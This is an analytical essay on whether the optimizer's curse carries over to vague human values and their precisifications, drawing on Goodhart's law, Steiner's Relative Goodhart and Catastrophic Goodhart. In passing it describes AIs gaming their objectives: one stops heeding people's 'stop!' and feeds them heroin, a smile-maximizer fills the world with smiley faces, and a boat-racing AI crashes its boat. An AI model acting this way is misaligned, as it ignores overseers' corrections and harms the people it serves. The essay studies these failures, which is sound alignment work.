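# The optimizer's curse across precisifications of vague human values

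## The optimizer's curse and the vagueness of values

The optimizer's curse is a result in decision analysis. A person who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect that estimate to be too high, even if every estimate was unbiased before the choice. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved and named the result in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

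Smith and Winkler assume that each option has one true value, which can be estimated with error. Much of what people care about doesn't obviously fit that assumption. "Happy" and "a good life" are vague terms. They have clear cases, but also borderline cases where no fact seems to settle whether they apply. Such values can be made precise in several ways, which philosophers call precisifications or *sharpenings*, and none has a better claim than the rest. If a powerful optimizer maximizes just one sharpening, does the outcome it picks tend to be extreme under that sharpening and poor under the others? This would resemble the optimizer's curse, but whether the analogy holds depends on the details of both ideas.

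### Why the highest estimate is too high

Smith and Winkler write μ_i for the true value of option i and V_i for its estimate. By "true value" they mean the expected value that the decision maker would arrive at with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate comes from a limited study, such as a $50,000 consulting job where the full analysis would cost millions. Smith and Winkler assume that the estimates are unbiased, so that if one could run the study of option i over and over, the average of V_i would equal μ_i. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. The expected disappointment is the average amount by which that option's estimate exceeds its true value.

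Their simplest example has three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is zero plus an independent error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The error for any one option averages zero, but the decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of the three averages 0.85. She therefore overestimates the value of her choice by 0.85 on average. The overestimate scales with the noise, so if the errors had a standard deviation of $1 million, it would average $850,000.

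The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints Smith and Winkler's figures, which are 1.03 standard deviations with four equal options and 1.54 with ten. Each further option adds another chance of a large overestimate, and picking the highest estimate tends to select such errors. A single estimate has about a 16% chance of being more than one standard deviation too high. The chance that at least one estimate is that much too high is about 40% with three options and about 82% with ten. The growth slows as options are added, at least with normal errors. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a textbook figure of around two standard deviations for thirty options.

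The general proof is short. Call the chosen option k and the truly best option b. Then

V_k − μ_k ≥ V_k − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because b is truly best, so μ_b is at least as large as μ_k. The second holds because k has the highest estimate, so V_k is at least as large as V_b. Averaged over the possible errors, the right-hand term is zero because the estimate of b is unbiased, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero. (We can't apply the same unbiasedness argument directly to k, because the errors determine which option is k.) The proof doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors.

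The size of the disappointment depends a lot on how much the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler also set the three true values to −Δ, 0 and Δ while keeping the noise at 1. A simulation error made their original disappointment figures for this case wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. At Δ = 1, the original paper gave 0.22, but the correct figure is more than twice that.

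| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment (corrected) | Chance of picking the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the expected overestimate when the true values vary at random. It is the standard deviation of the noise, times the expected highest of N standard normal draws, times √(1 − λ), where N is the number of options and λ is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between them. With ten options, the expected overestimate is about 1.09 standard deviations of the noise if half of the variation is real, compared with 1.54 if none of it is.

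The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options share the same errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally valuable options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen estimate is too high on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the average disappointment is zero. An oil company comparing ways to develop a single field is in a similar position, because a wrong estimate of the amount of oil affects every plan. Errors that run in opposite directions make the curse worse.

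The decision maker can be disappointed without having chosen badly. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the problem is the over-optimistic estimate. In the example with three worthless options, she loses nothing by her choice, since the other two are just as worthless. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) makes the distinction exact by measuring how far the winner's estimate exceeds the winner's own true value and how far it exceeds the true value of the best option. The first overestimate minus the second is the *regret*, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of the best one available. With three equal options, both overestimates average 0.85 and the regret is zero. With Δ = 1, the decision maker picks a wrong option about 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, so her average regret is at least 0.27, or half of the 0.54 disappointment.

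The curse is also one cause of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once somebody optimizes it. Estimates can track the true values well across the whole range of options and still be too high for the option with the highest estimate.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the decision maker writes down a prior, a probability distribution over what the true values might be. She also states how noisy each estimate is. She then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the estimates, and ranks the options by their posterior means, which are their revised expected values.

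When the prior and the noise are both normal, the revised value is a weighted average of the estimate V_i and the prior mean m, αV_i + (1 − α)m. The weight α equals τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ that of the errors. If true values vary as much as the errors do, α is one half, and an estimate of 2 with a prior mean of 0 shrinks to 1. If the true values don't vary at all, as in the example with three worthless options, α is zero and every revised value equals the prior mean.

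If every estimate is equally noisy and all the options have the same prior, shrinking the estimates changes what the decision maker expects but not which option she picks. With unequal noise, it can change the choice too. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled with its exact contents, 50 coins. Each of the other nine labels is the true number plus the difference between two random numbers of up to 20. The highest of those labels is 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins, so anyone who takes the labels at face value picks that box and gets five fewer coins than the first box holds. Suppose instead that the decision maker uses the average of the nine noisy labels, about 49, as her prior mean. Nearly all the spread among them then looks like noise, the 60 shrinks to just under 50, and she picks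 the first box.

The remedy works because the decision maker chooses knowing the estimates but not the true values, and an option's posterior mean is, by definition, its average true value given those estimates. So whichever option the estimates lead her to pick, its true value will on average match what she expected. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof and also shows that ranking by posterior means picks options that are on average at least as good as those the raw estimates favour.

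But both results require the prior to match the distribution that the true values come from. A very flat prior barely changes the estimates, so the curse returns. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that this is the likely direction of error, since people who know little tend to choose priors that are too wide. Smith and Winkler suggest a partial solution, a hierarchical prior, which uses the estimates themselves to infer the typical value. This helps with finding a usable prior, but it still assumes that there is a true value. It is much less clear whether Bayesian methods can work without one.

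### Vague values and their sharpenings

For Smith and Winkler, a true value is whatever an unlimited analysis would find, but some questions seem to have no answer for any analysis to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* starts with a boy who is hard to classify as obese or not just by looking at him. His mother can work out his body mass index and, if that is indecisive, consult a weight-for-height chart. If some further test would settle the matter, he is a borderline case only relative to the tests tried so far. If no possible test would settle it, he is an absolute borderline case, and one starts to suspect a problem with the concept of obesity. Vagueness is like the absolute case, whereas estimation noise is like the relative one.

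Moral and evaluative words seem to behave the same way. Constantinescu argues in *Moral Vagueness* that they show all the standard symptoms of vagueness. Someone who has told a few polite lies is still honest and someone who lies constantly is not, but it is implausible that one particular white lie marks the boundary. One person can also be much more honest than another without being more honest by any exact amount. Not everyone accepts this. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that legal questions always have determinate answers, and later extended the view to ethics. But other examples are easy to find. Drawing 5,000 millilitres of blood for a test is wrong and drawing one millilitre isn't, and nobody can say at which millilitre it becomes wrong.

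The standard way of handling such cases comes from *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975), which treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Fine invents a predicate, "nice", with just two rules: numbers above 15 are nice, and numbers below 13 are not. The rules leave 13, 14 and 15 open, and more research into those numbers won't settle whether they are nice. We can only settle it by extending the meaning of "nice", and there is more than one way to do that.

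The *admissible* sharpenings are those that respect the clear cases and the connections among borderline cases, which Fine calls penumbral connections. Suppose Herbert is borderline bald. We may count him as bald or not, but if we count him as bald, we must also count a man with fewer hairs as bald. Likewise, if one life is borderline happy and a second is plainly better, then the second is at least as happy, so no admissible sharpening counts only the first as happy.

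Suppose that a good life consists of pleasure and autonomy, each scored from 0 to 10. (*The Elements of Well-Being* defends a longer list that adds friendship, significant achievement and important knowledge, but two elements are enough to show the structure.) Suppose also that there is no fact about the exact weights of pleasure and autonomy, except that each counts for at least 30% of the total. Each admissible sharpening is then a weight w on pleasure between 0.3 and 0.7, and the value of a life is w × pleasure + (1 − w) × autonomy.

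An ordinary life that scores 5 on both pleasure and autonomy is worth 5 whatever the weight. A life with pleasure 8 and autonomy 6 is better under every admissible sharpening, so it is a clear case of "better than the ordinary life". A life with pleasure 9 and autonomy 2 is a borderline case. Let v_s be the value function that puts a weight of 0.7 on pleasure and v_t the one that puts 0.3 on it. This life is worth 6.9 under v_s, well above the ordinary life, and 4.1 under v_t, well below it. The ranking reverses at a weight of about 0.43. The case would remain borderline even if the scores of 9 and 2 had no error.

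The settled connections also appear in the arithmetic. If the first life's autonomy rises from 2 to 3 and its pleasure stays at 9, every weight that ranked it above the ordinary life still does. A weight of 0.9 on pleasure is inadmissible because it would rank a life with pleasure 6 and no autonomy above the ordinary life, whereas every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 ranks that life below the ordinary one.

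The limits of 0.3 and 0.7 are suspiciously exact. Many philosophers think that "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own, just as it is unclear when twilight begins. If so, some weights near the limits are neither clearly admissible nor clearly inadmissible. Fixed limits are a simplification, and an argument that depends on exactly where they fall deserves some suspicion.

Philosophers disagree about what vagueness implies for truth. *Epistemicism* is the view that vagueness is ignorance of a sharp boundary, so pleasure has one exact correct weight that nobody can discover. On this view, the pleasant, unfree life either is or isn't better than the ordinary one, and people don't know which. *Supervaluationism*, which Fine defends, is the view that a claim is true only if it is true on every admissible sharpening, and false only if it is false on every one. "The pleasant, unfree life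 is better than the ordinary one" is then neither true nor false, but "either it is better or it isn't" is still true because it holds at every weight.

The choice between these theories affects first whether the curse applies at all, and then whether picking the pleasant, unfree life is a mistake. For an epistemicist, the correct weight is another unknown, though an unusually hard one to resolve, and every life has a true value that an estimate can exceed. For a supervaluationist, even an analysis with unlimited resources would end with a range from 4.1 to 6.9, so there is no single μ to subtract from the estimate.

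## What the curse becomes when there is no true value to miss

Smith and Winkler measure disappointment by subtracting an option's true value from its estimated value. When the value is vague, the natural replacement is to subtract the option's value under one sharpening from its value under another. Suppose an optimizer picks x_s, the best option under v_s, and we evaluate it under another admissible sharpening, v_t. If x_s is the pleasant, unfree life (pleasure 9, autonomy 2), it is worth 6.9 under v_s and 4.1 under v_t. Both numbers are exactly right, so the difference of 2.8 isn't an error that a longer study would shrink.

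Smith and Winkler's proof doesn't carry over as it stands. Its last step averages over the possible errors in the estimate, and v_s isn't an estimate of v_t, so there are no errors to average over. But we can average over which sharpening the optimizer maximizes. Let x_t be the best option under v_t. Then

[v_s(x_s) − v_t(x_s)] + [v_t(x_t) − v_s(x_t)] = [v_s(x_s) − v_s(x_t)] + [v_t(x_t) − v_t(x_s)] ≥ 0

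The left side adds two differences: how much higher x_s scores under v_s than under v_t, and how much higher x_t scores under v_t than under v_s. The right side has the same four terms in another order. Neither of its brackets can be negative, because x_s is best under v_s and x_t is best under v_t. So if a coin toss decides which sharpening the optimizer maximizes, its choice will on average score at least as high under that sharpening as under the other. This holds even without noise, and for any set of options that has a best one under each sharpening. The inequality doesn't show that the difference is large, or that the choice is bad under the other sharpening.

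### From noisy estimates to a wrong objective

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, had already partly extended the optimizer's curse from noisy estimates to conflicting standards. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes his idea as a combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. Let V be what people really value and U the measure that an AI maximizes instead. A search for very high U will tend to find options where U is above V, as in the optimizer's curse.

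The search also tends to select options for which U is unreliable. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among these worse actions averages about $96, so picking the highest estimate overall selects one of them about 90% of the time.

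Better information would cure that problem, but not the second one Yudkowsky describes. He distinguishes U from T, the formal target that the designers gave the AI in the hope that it would capture V. U is now the AI's current estimate of T. As the AI learns more, U converges on T, but any difference between T and V remains. Suppose the designers define human values by some property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats a shout of "stop!" as evidence about T. Later it scans a brain, works out T exactly, and finds that the best outcome under T is to feed people heroin. After that, the AI can learn nothing more about T from people's shouts.

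Like this AI after the scan, an optimizer that maximizes a single sharpening has no uncertainty left about its objective. Yudkowsky can explain the AI's failure by saying that T did not match V. But if v_s is an admissible sharpening, there may be no true value that it failed to match.

According to Arbital, nobody had worked out exactly when Goodhart's Curse applies. For example, if U and V are positively correlated and jointly normal, picking the highest U is still the best way to get a high V, and V will probably be very high. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) later found that when U equals V plus an independent error, whether the curse applies depends heavily on how common extreme errors are.

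### Steiner's case against True Values

Charlie Steiner set out to write about AI designs that avoid Goodhart's law, but concluded that the usual framing of the problem led to nonsense. Under that framing, an AI does harm whenever its objective differs from people's true values, so its designers have to find those values, but Steiner thinks there is no unique set to find. *Reducing Goodhart* (2021), Steiner's sequence of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that extracting any values from a human is a "theory-laden act of inference".

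An observer who wants to infer a person's values has to decide which physical system counts as the person, what state the environment is in, how to get from behaviour to preferences, how to resolve inconsistencies, and how to extend the result to new situations. Steiner holds that no single way of making these choices is privileged, and that different choices can give very different values. Two observers can agree on every fact about a reluctant addict while one models the addict as wanting heroin and the other doesn't.

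These choices might only show that true values are hard to infer. A person could have definite values that no observer knows how to extract, which an epistemicist about vagueness would find natural. But Steiner mainly criticizes a narrower assumption, that a person has a utility function against which we can score an AI's results. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects that assumption on different grounds, arguing that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values, roughly the rich meaning of words like "honest" or "cruel".

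### Relative Goodhart

Steiner calls the usual version of Goodhart's law *Absolute Goodhart* because it compares an AI's objective with fixed true values. The alternative, *Relative Goodhart*, replaces "proxy" with one model of human values and "True Values" with other reasonable models, especially those that people find obvious when they reason in words. The law then describes a conflict between models, in which strong pressure to make the world extremely good according to one model often makes it bad according to others.

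Steiner gives the example of liking both dancing and sugar, but in different senses of "like". The model behind "I like dancing" divides a day into activities, such as dancing or taking the bus. The model behind "I like tasting sugar" describes brief sensations. An AI that used only the model of sensations might keep Steiner at home eating sugar, which is not what Steiner wants.

Steiner applies the same replacement to Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which lists four ways a proxy can fail when somebody optimizes it. Two sharpenings of "happy" can illustrate the replacement. One measures a person's moods and the other measures their satisfaction with life as a whole.

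The optimizer's curse is a case of what Garrabrant calls regressional failure, which occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise. In the relative version, the mood score has a part that correlates with satisfaction and a remainder that doesn't, and a search for excellent moods selects for both. Steiner adds a pressure towards variance, so the search will favour the kinds of life in which the remainder varies most, just as selection favoured the five unreliable estimates in Arbital's example.

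Causal failure occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who takes up basketball to become taller. If people are often in a good mood because their lives are going well, mood and satisfaction will be correlated, but a drug could lift their mood without making them more satisfied. Steiner describes a related problem with models at different levels of detail, where an intervention can change things in the detailed model without changing the coarse one.

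Extremal failure occurs when a proxy's usual relationship to the goal breaks down at extreme values of the proxy. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, judging lives by mood and by satisfaction might give similar results for ordinary lives but different results for lives unlike any that people have led. Adversarial failure requires another party with its own goals, such as an aspiring professional basketball player who lies about his height. In the relative version, a drug company could push for the mood-based sharpening because its product scores well on it.

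Steiner also sees the relative version as an opportunity, because people can check one model against another, even though nobody can check an AI's objective against unknown true values. This changes the sensible response to regressional failure. Garrabrant recommends choosing the option with the highest proxy value anyway, because it is still the best bet. That makes sense when the goal can't be evaluated directly, but someone who can write down v_t can calculate v_t(x_s) before acting instead of betting on the proxy.

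But the check is only as good as the list of models. Some models clearly don't belong on it, such as one that assumes people always wanted whatever they did. Steiner proposes that an AI learn from people how they want it to model them. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the sequence, Steiner admits that this is self-referential and accepts the circularity. Steiner also grants that the outcome of such a process depends on its starting point.

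Steiner's models are also a broader class than sharpenings. Liking dancing and liking sugar are two preferences that would compete for the same evening even if every word involved had an exact meaning. Sharpenings all belong to a single value and agree on its clear cases. Many familiar examples of Goodhart's law concern clear cases. For instance, an AI trained to win a boat race left the boat crashed and on fire, which is a failure under any reasonable model. Steiner says the relative version looks different only on harder problems, where people's preferences conflict or their models stop agreeing.

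### Three grades of "poor under the others"

"Bad under other interpretations" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one may not support another.

The *gap*, v_s(x_s) − v_t(x_s), is how much better the chosen option looks under the optimized sharpening than under the other. It is the closest counterpart of Smith and Winkler's disappointment. *Regret*, now measured under v_t, is v_t(x_t) − v_t(x_s). A *loss against the status quo* occurs if the chosen option is worse under v_t than leaving things as they are.

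The earlier example of pleasure and autonomy shows how these can differ. The status quo is the ordinary life, which scores 5 on both and is always available. As before, pleasure has a weight of 0.7 in v_s and 0.3 in v_t. Each row gives a different set of alternatives, written as (pleasure, autonomy).

| Alternatives to the ordinary life | Choice under v_s | Gap | Regret under v_t | Choice compared with the ordinary life under v_t |
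| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (8, 6) | (8, 6) | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 better |
| (9, 4) and (4, 10) | (9, 4) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 better |
| (9, 2) | (9, 2) | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 worse |

With (8, 6) on offer, there is a gap even though both sharpenings favour the same life. With (9, 4) and (4, 10), the regret is three times as large as in the last row, but the choice is still better than the ordinary life under every admissible weight. Only (9, 2) leaves the person worse off under v_t. Regret can occur without a loss against the status quo, but such a loss always implies at least as much regret, provided that keeping the status quo was an option.

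The translated regressional argument in Relative Goodhart shows only that an option will tend to look less good under other models than under the optimized one. The outcome could still be one that everyone should welcome. Showing that it is bad under the other models requires a further argument about the available options.

Maximizing one measure can also cause a terrible loss by a second measure, even if maximizing the second causes no loss by the first. Arbital describes an AI that maximizes smiles and fills the world with tiny molecular smiley faces, which contain no happiness. An AI that maximized happiness would produce more smiles than there are today, though perhaps only 10⁻³⁰ of the possible number. The happy world therefore has enormous regret measured in smiles but no loss against the status quo, while the world of smiley faces is a terrible loss measured in happiness. A count of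 smiley faces isn't an admissible sharpening of happiness, but two admissible sharpenings could have the same asymmetry.

### Comparing scales across sharpenings

The gap subtracts a number under v_t from a number under v_s, so it only makes sense if both use a common scale. Suppose the only options are the ordinary life and (9, 2), worth 5 and 4.1 under v_t. Doubling every value under v_t makes them worth 10 and 8.2, without changing which lives are better under v_t or how the differences between them compare. But the gap goes from 2.8 to −1.3, so (9, 2) now appears better under v_t than under v_s, even though it is still worse than the ordinary life under v_t.

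The original numbers looked comparable because the weights on pleasure and autonomy summed to 1. That was a convention, and the vague idea of a good life has no unit. The coin-toss result is more robust, because each bracket on its right-hand side compares two options under the same sharpening. After the doubling, the two gaps are −1.3 and 5, and their sum is still positive.

Measuring regret requires only the scale of v_t. Doubling the values doubles the regret, but it also doubles every other difference under v_t. When the alternatives were (9, 4) and (4, 10), the best life was 3.2 better than the ordinary one under v_t, and the choice gave up 2.7 of that, or about 84%. This percentage stays the same after any change of unit or zero point. A ranking alone wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show whether the choice gave up nearly all of the possible improvement or hardly any.

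A ranking is enough to establish a loss against the status quo, but the baseline must be definite. If the ordinary life would decline to 4 on both scores without intervention, then (9, 2), which scores 4.1 under v_t, is worse than the present but slightly better than doing nothing.

One could try to create a common scale by setting the status quo to zero under both sharpenings. If x_s is a loss under v_t, the gap is positive whatever the units, because x_s can't be worth less than zero under v_s. If x_s is an improvement under both, the sign of the gap can still depend on the units.

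Another method sets the best option to 1 and the worst to 0 under each sharpening. The gap then equals the regret, because both sharpenings give their best option the same value. But the result depends on options nobody would choose. With only the ordinary life and (9, 2) available, the gap is 1. Adding a wretched life that scores 0 on both pleasure and autonomy reduces the gap to 0.18, although the optimizer's choice doesn't change.

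The problem is harder for Steiner's models, which may not describe the same things. The model of activities doesn't include a moment of sweetness, and the model of sensations doesn't include an evening of dancing, so neither gives a rate of exchange between the two. *Goodhart: Endgame* lists comparing preferences across such different descriptions of the world as one of its unsolved problems.

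## What selection alone does: correlated and heavy-tailed sharpenings

Some divergence between v_s and v_t would occur simply because an optimizer that maximizes v_s picks the highest of many scores. The optimizer might also do badly under v_t because gains under one sharpening use up what is needed for gains under the other, or because its search ends at options so strange that moral views disagree about them even though they usually agree.

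To isolate the effect of selection, suppose that an option's value under each sharpening is the sum of a common part, which is the same under every sharpening, and a part specific to that sharpening. For "a good life", the common part might reflect health and security, which count on any reasonable account, and the specific parts might reflect how each account treats solitude or risk. Suppose also that all these parts vary independently across options. Then a life with an unusually large part specific to v_s is, on average, no worse than other lives on the common part or on the part specific to v_t.

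### Normal distributions

The simplest version gives every part a normal distribution. If we scale both sharpenings so that the average option is worth 0 and the standard deviation is 1, the common part's share of the variance, r, is also the correlation between v_s and v_t. In the example with pleasure and autonomy, if the two scores varied independently and by the same amount, the sharpenings that put weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on pleasure would correlate at about 0.72. Each would correlate at about 0.93 with the sharpening that weights pleasure and autonomy equally.

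Write m_n for the expected highest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The optimizer picks the highest v_s out of n options, so x_s is worth m_n under v_s on average. To find its value under v_t, split v_t into two pieces:

v_t(x) = r × v_s(x) + remainder

The remainder averages zero and, with normal distributions, is independent of v_s. Since the optimizer chose x_s using only v_s, the remainder for x_s still averages zero, so x_s is worth r × m_n under v_t on average. This is a special case of a lemma by the statisticians David and Galambos, which *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates for options of any rank.

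The best option under v_t is worth m_n under v_t, by symmetry. The average regret is therefore m_n − r × m_n, or (1 − r) × m_n, and the average gap is the same. If r is zero, the gap is m_n, which equals Smith and Winkler's disappointment with n equally good options. The rule for predicting v_t also matches their remedy, which is to shrink a noisy estimate towards the prior mean. Someone who knows only that an option scores 3 under v_s should expect it to score 3r under v_t.

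The essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives m_n as 2.51 for 100 options. For larger searches, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula m_n ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which works up to 100 million options.

| Options | x_s under v_s | x_s under v_t (r = 0.9) | Gap and regret (r = 0.9) | x_s under v_t (r = 0.5) | Gap and regret (r = 0.5) |
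| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.32 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 | 2.43 | 2.43 |

The gap grows with the number of options, as the optimizer's curse would suggest, but the chosen option also gets better under v_t. With a million options and a correlation of only 0.5, x_s is on average better under v_t than about 99% of the options. At the same correlation, the chance that x_s is worse than the average option under v_t falls from about 20% with ten options to 3% with a thousand and 0.3% with a million.

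The optimizer gets the same fraction r of the improvement over the average option that v_t would have allowed, whether it searches ten options or a million. The absolute gap grows slowly because m_n does. Going from a million options to a billion raises m_n only from 4.86 to 6.07.

Optimization can still produce a loss relative to the status quo, because the status quo may be much better than the average option. If the status quo is worth 1 under v_t and r is 0.5, the best of ten options under v_s is a loss on average, but the best of a thousand is an improvement. If the status quo is worth 3, the optimizer has to search through about a billion options to match it on average. In this model, though, searching through enough options always removes the average loss.

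### Different winners

If the search is large enough, x_s will rarely be the best option under v_t, even when it is very good under v_t. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis 2014) popularized this point. For example, the fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the very best, and thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player but don't play in the NBA.

Lewis thinks hidden trade-offs, such as very tall players being less agile, are common but not needed to explain these examples. In his toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence. They are probably about average in conscientiousness, and none of them is likely to be two standard deviations above. But around 500 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence,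 and about ten of those should also be two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. Those ten each have a combined score of five, compared with a typical four among the most intelligent, so the wealthiest person tends to come from the larger group just below the top in intelligence.

Lewis also gives a rule of thumb that matches the formula above. With a coefficient of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average on one measure should be about two above average on the other. He calls the coefficient R-square and takes it to mean that one measure explains half the variance of the other. His arithmetic is right if the coefficient is the correlation r, but a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variance.

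As *Asymptotic independence for unimodal densities* (2009) recounts, Sibuya showed that the two variables in a bivariate normal distribution are asymptotically independent, whatever their correlation. Roughly, as the sample grows, knowing the highest value of one variable tells you less and less about the highest value of the other. However, Hashorva, Peng and Weng (2014) note in *Maxima of a triangular array of multivariate Gaussian sequence* that the highest values can remain dependent if the correlation itself approaches 1 as the sample grows.

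Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, connect this to the chance of a double winner. They studied whether a single storm causes the record rainfall at two weather stations. For a given option to win under both sharpenings, each of the other n − 1 options must score lower under both. Given that option's scores, let F be the chance that one other option scores lower under both. The chance of a double winner is then n times the average of Fⁿ⁻¹. As n grows, this chance falls to zero exactly when the two highest values become independent.

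With two options and a correlation of 0.5, the same option is best under both sharpenings two times out of three. In simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a 50% chance of this required a correlation of about 0.78 with ten options and 0.91 with 100. The chance falls more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of options, although the essay says it approaches 1/n. In the essay's own simulations with a correlation of 0.25, the chance is 1.8 times 1/n with ten options and 2.2 times 1/n with twenty. If two sharpenings are highly correlated, the same option should be best under both fairly often, even in large searches.

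The optimizer can choose well even when the winners differ. At a correlation of 0.9, the winners differ about half the time among 70 options, but the average regret is less than a quarter of a standard deviation. According to the essay, the winners will differ in a large enough sample even at a correlation of 0.9999.

### The worst of many sharpenings

A vague value usually has more than two sharpenings, and an option that does well under a typical one may still do badly under some. Suppose there are K others besides v_s, each with an independent specific part. The common part of x_s is worth r × m_n on average, and it counts under all of them. Each specific part has a standard deviation of √(1 − r), and the lowest of K such draws averages −√(1 − r) × m_K. So the average value of x_s under whichever of the K sharpenings likes it least is

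r × m_n − √(1 − r) × m_K

With a correlation of 0.5 and 100 other sharpenings, the second term is 1.77. The best of ten options is worth about −1.0 under the least favourable sharpening, well below the average option. The best of a thousand is worth −0.15, and the best of a million is worth 0.66. The value reaches zero at around 3,000 options. At a correlation of 0.9, even the best of ten options is worth 0.59 under the worst of 100 sharpenings, and its value would fall to zero only with roughly 95,000 sharpenings.

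If the number of other sharpenings equals the number of options, the formula becomes (r − √(1 − r)) × m_n. When r is below about 0.62, this value is negative and becomes more negative as both numbers grow together.

These numbers are negative because each is an average under the worst of many sharpenings, not because of selection. At a correlation of 0.5, an option picked at random would average −1.77 under the worst of 100 sharpenings, and choosing the best of ten under v_s raises that to −1.0. The low values still matter for anyone who wants an outcome that is *determinately good*, meaning good under every admissible sharpening.

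K also has to count sharpenings that differ independently, which is a strong assumption. The pleasure and autonomy example has infinitely many sharpenings, one for each weight, but a life's value changes steadily with the weight, so its lowest value is always at 0.3 or 0.7 and checking those two is enough. A value with dozens of separate unclear elements would come closer to the model, because each element could be resolved against the chosen option.

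### Choosing a flattering sharpening

The same arithmetic applies in reverse if someone chooses the sharpening after seeing the option. If they evaluate any option under K sharpenings with independent specific parts, the highest value exceeds the common part by √(1 − r) × m_K on average. With 100 sharpenings, choosing the highest value adds an average of 1.77 to the option's apparent value at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.79 at 0.9, without changing the option.

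All of these sharpenings may be admissible and all the evaluations correct. A drug company that picks its definition of "feeling better" this way may have made no measurement errors, but its report is still misleading about how the drug performs under a typical definition.

Letting an optimizer also pick the most flattering sharpening for each option greatly inflates the reported value but, in this model, doesn't lead to a worse choice. With ten options, 100 sharpenings and a correlation of 0.5, the winner appears to be worth about 3.0 but is worth only about 1.0 under a typical other sharpening, which is still slightly better than the 0.77 from optimizing a single fixed sharpening. The choice improves because the highest of 100 specific parts is large for every option and varies little between options, so the common part has more influence on which option wins.

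### Heavy-tailed specific parts

The reassuring results above depend on how quickly the tails of the normal distribution thin out. Among draws at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are at least five above. The specific part therefore rarely produces an extreme total alone, and an optimizer selecting for one tends to pick an option with a high common part as well. If the specific part is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal or exponential distribution, it can produce an extreme total by itself.

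Suppose, for example, that the common part is either +1 or −1 with equal chances, so half of the options are good in a way all sharpenings recognize and half are bad. The optimizer picks at random among the options whose total under v_s exceeds some threshold. A good option passes if its specific part is above the threshold minus 1, and a bad option passes if its specific part is above the threshold plus 1. The selection favours good options more strongly when specific parts above the higher value are much rarer than those above the lower one. The table gives the average common part of the chosen option for three distributions of the specific part. In the last column, the chance that the specific part exceeds x is 1/x² for x ≥ 1.

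| Threshold under v_s | Normal | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

With a normal specific part, higher thresholds make a bad choice almost impossible. With an exponential one, a good option is about 7.4 times as likely to pass as a bad one, however high the threshold. With a heavy-tailed one, a specific part above 102 is nearly as common as one above 100, so a threshold of 101 barely distinguishes good options from bad ones. In this case strong selection undoes the benefit of mild selection, and the chosen option scores extremely high under v_s but is almost as likely to be bad as good by the standard that every sharpening shares.

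Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general theorem of this kind. They considered a proxy equal to true utility plus an error, but the mathematics is the same if the common part takes the place of utility and the part specific to v_s takes the place of the error. The theorem has four conditions:

- The common and specific parts are independent.
- The common part has a finite average.
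- The specific part is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. For two independent copies of it, the chance that their sum exceeds a very high level is about twice the chance that one copy does. In other words, when the sum is huge, a single huge term is almost always responsible. Power laws and lognormal distributions qualify.
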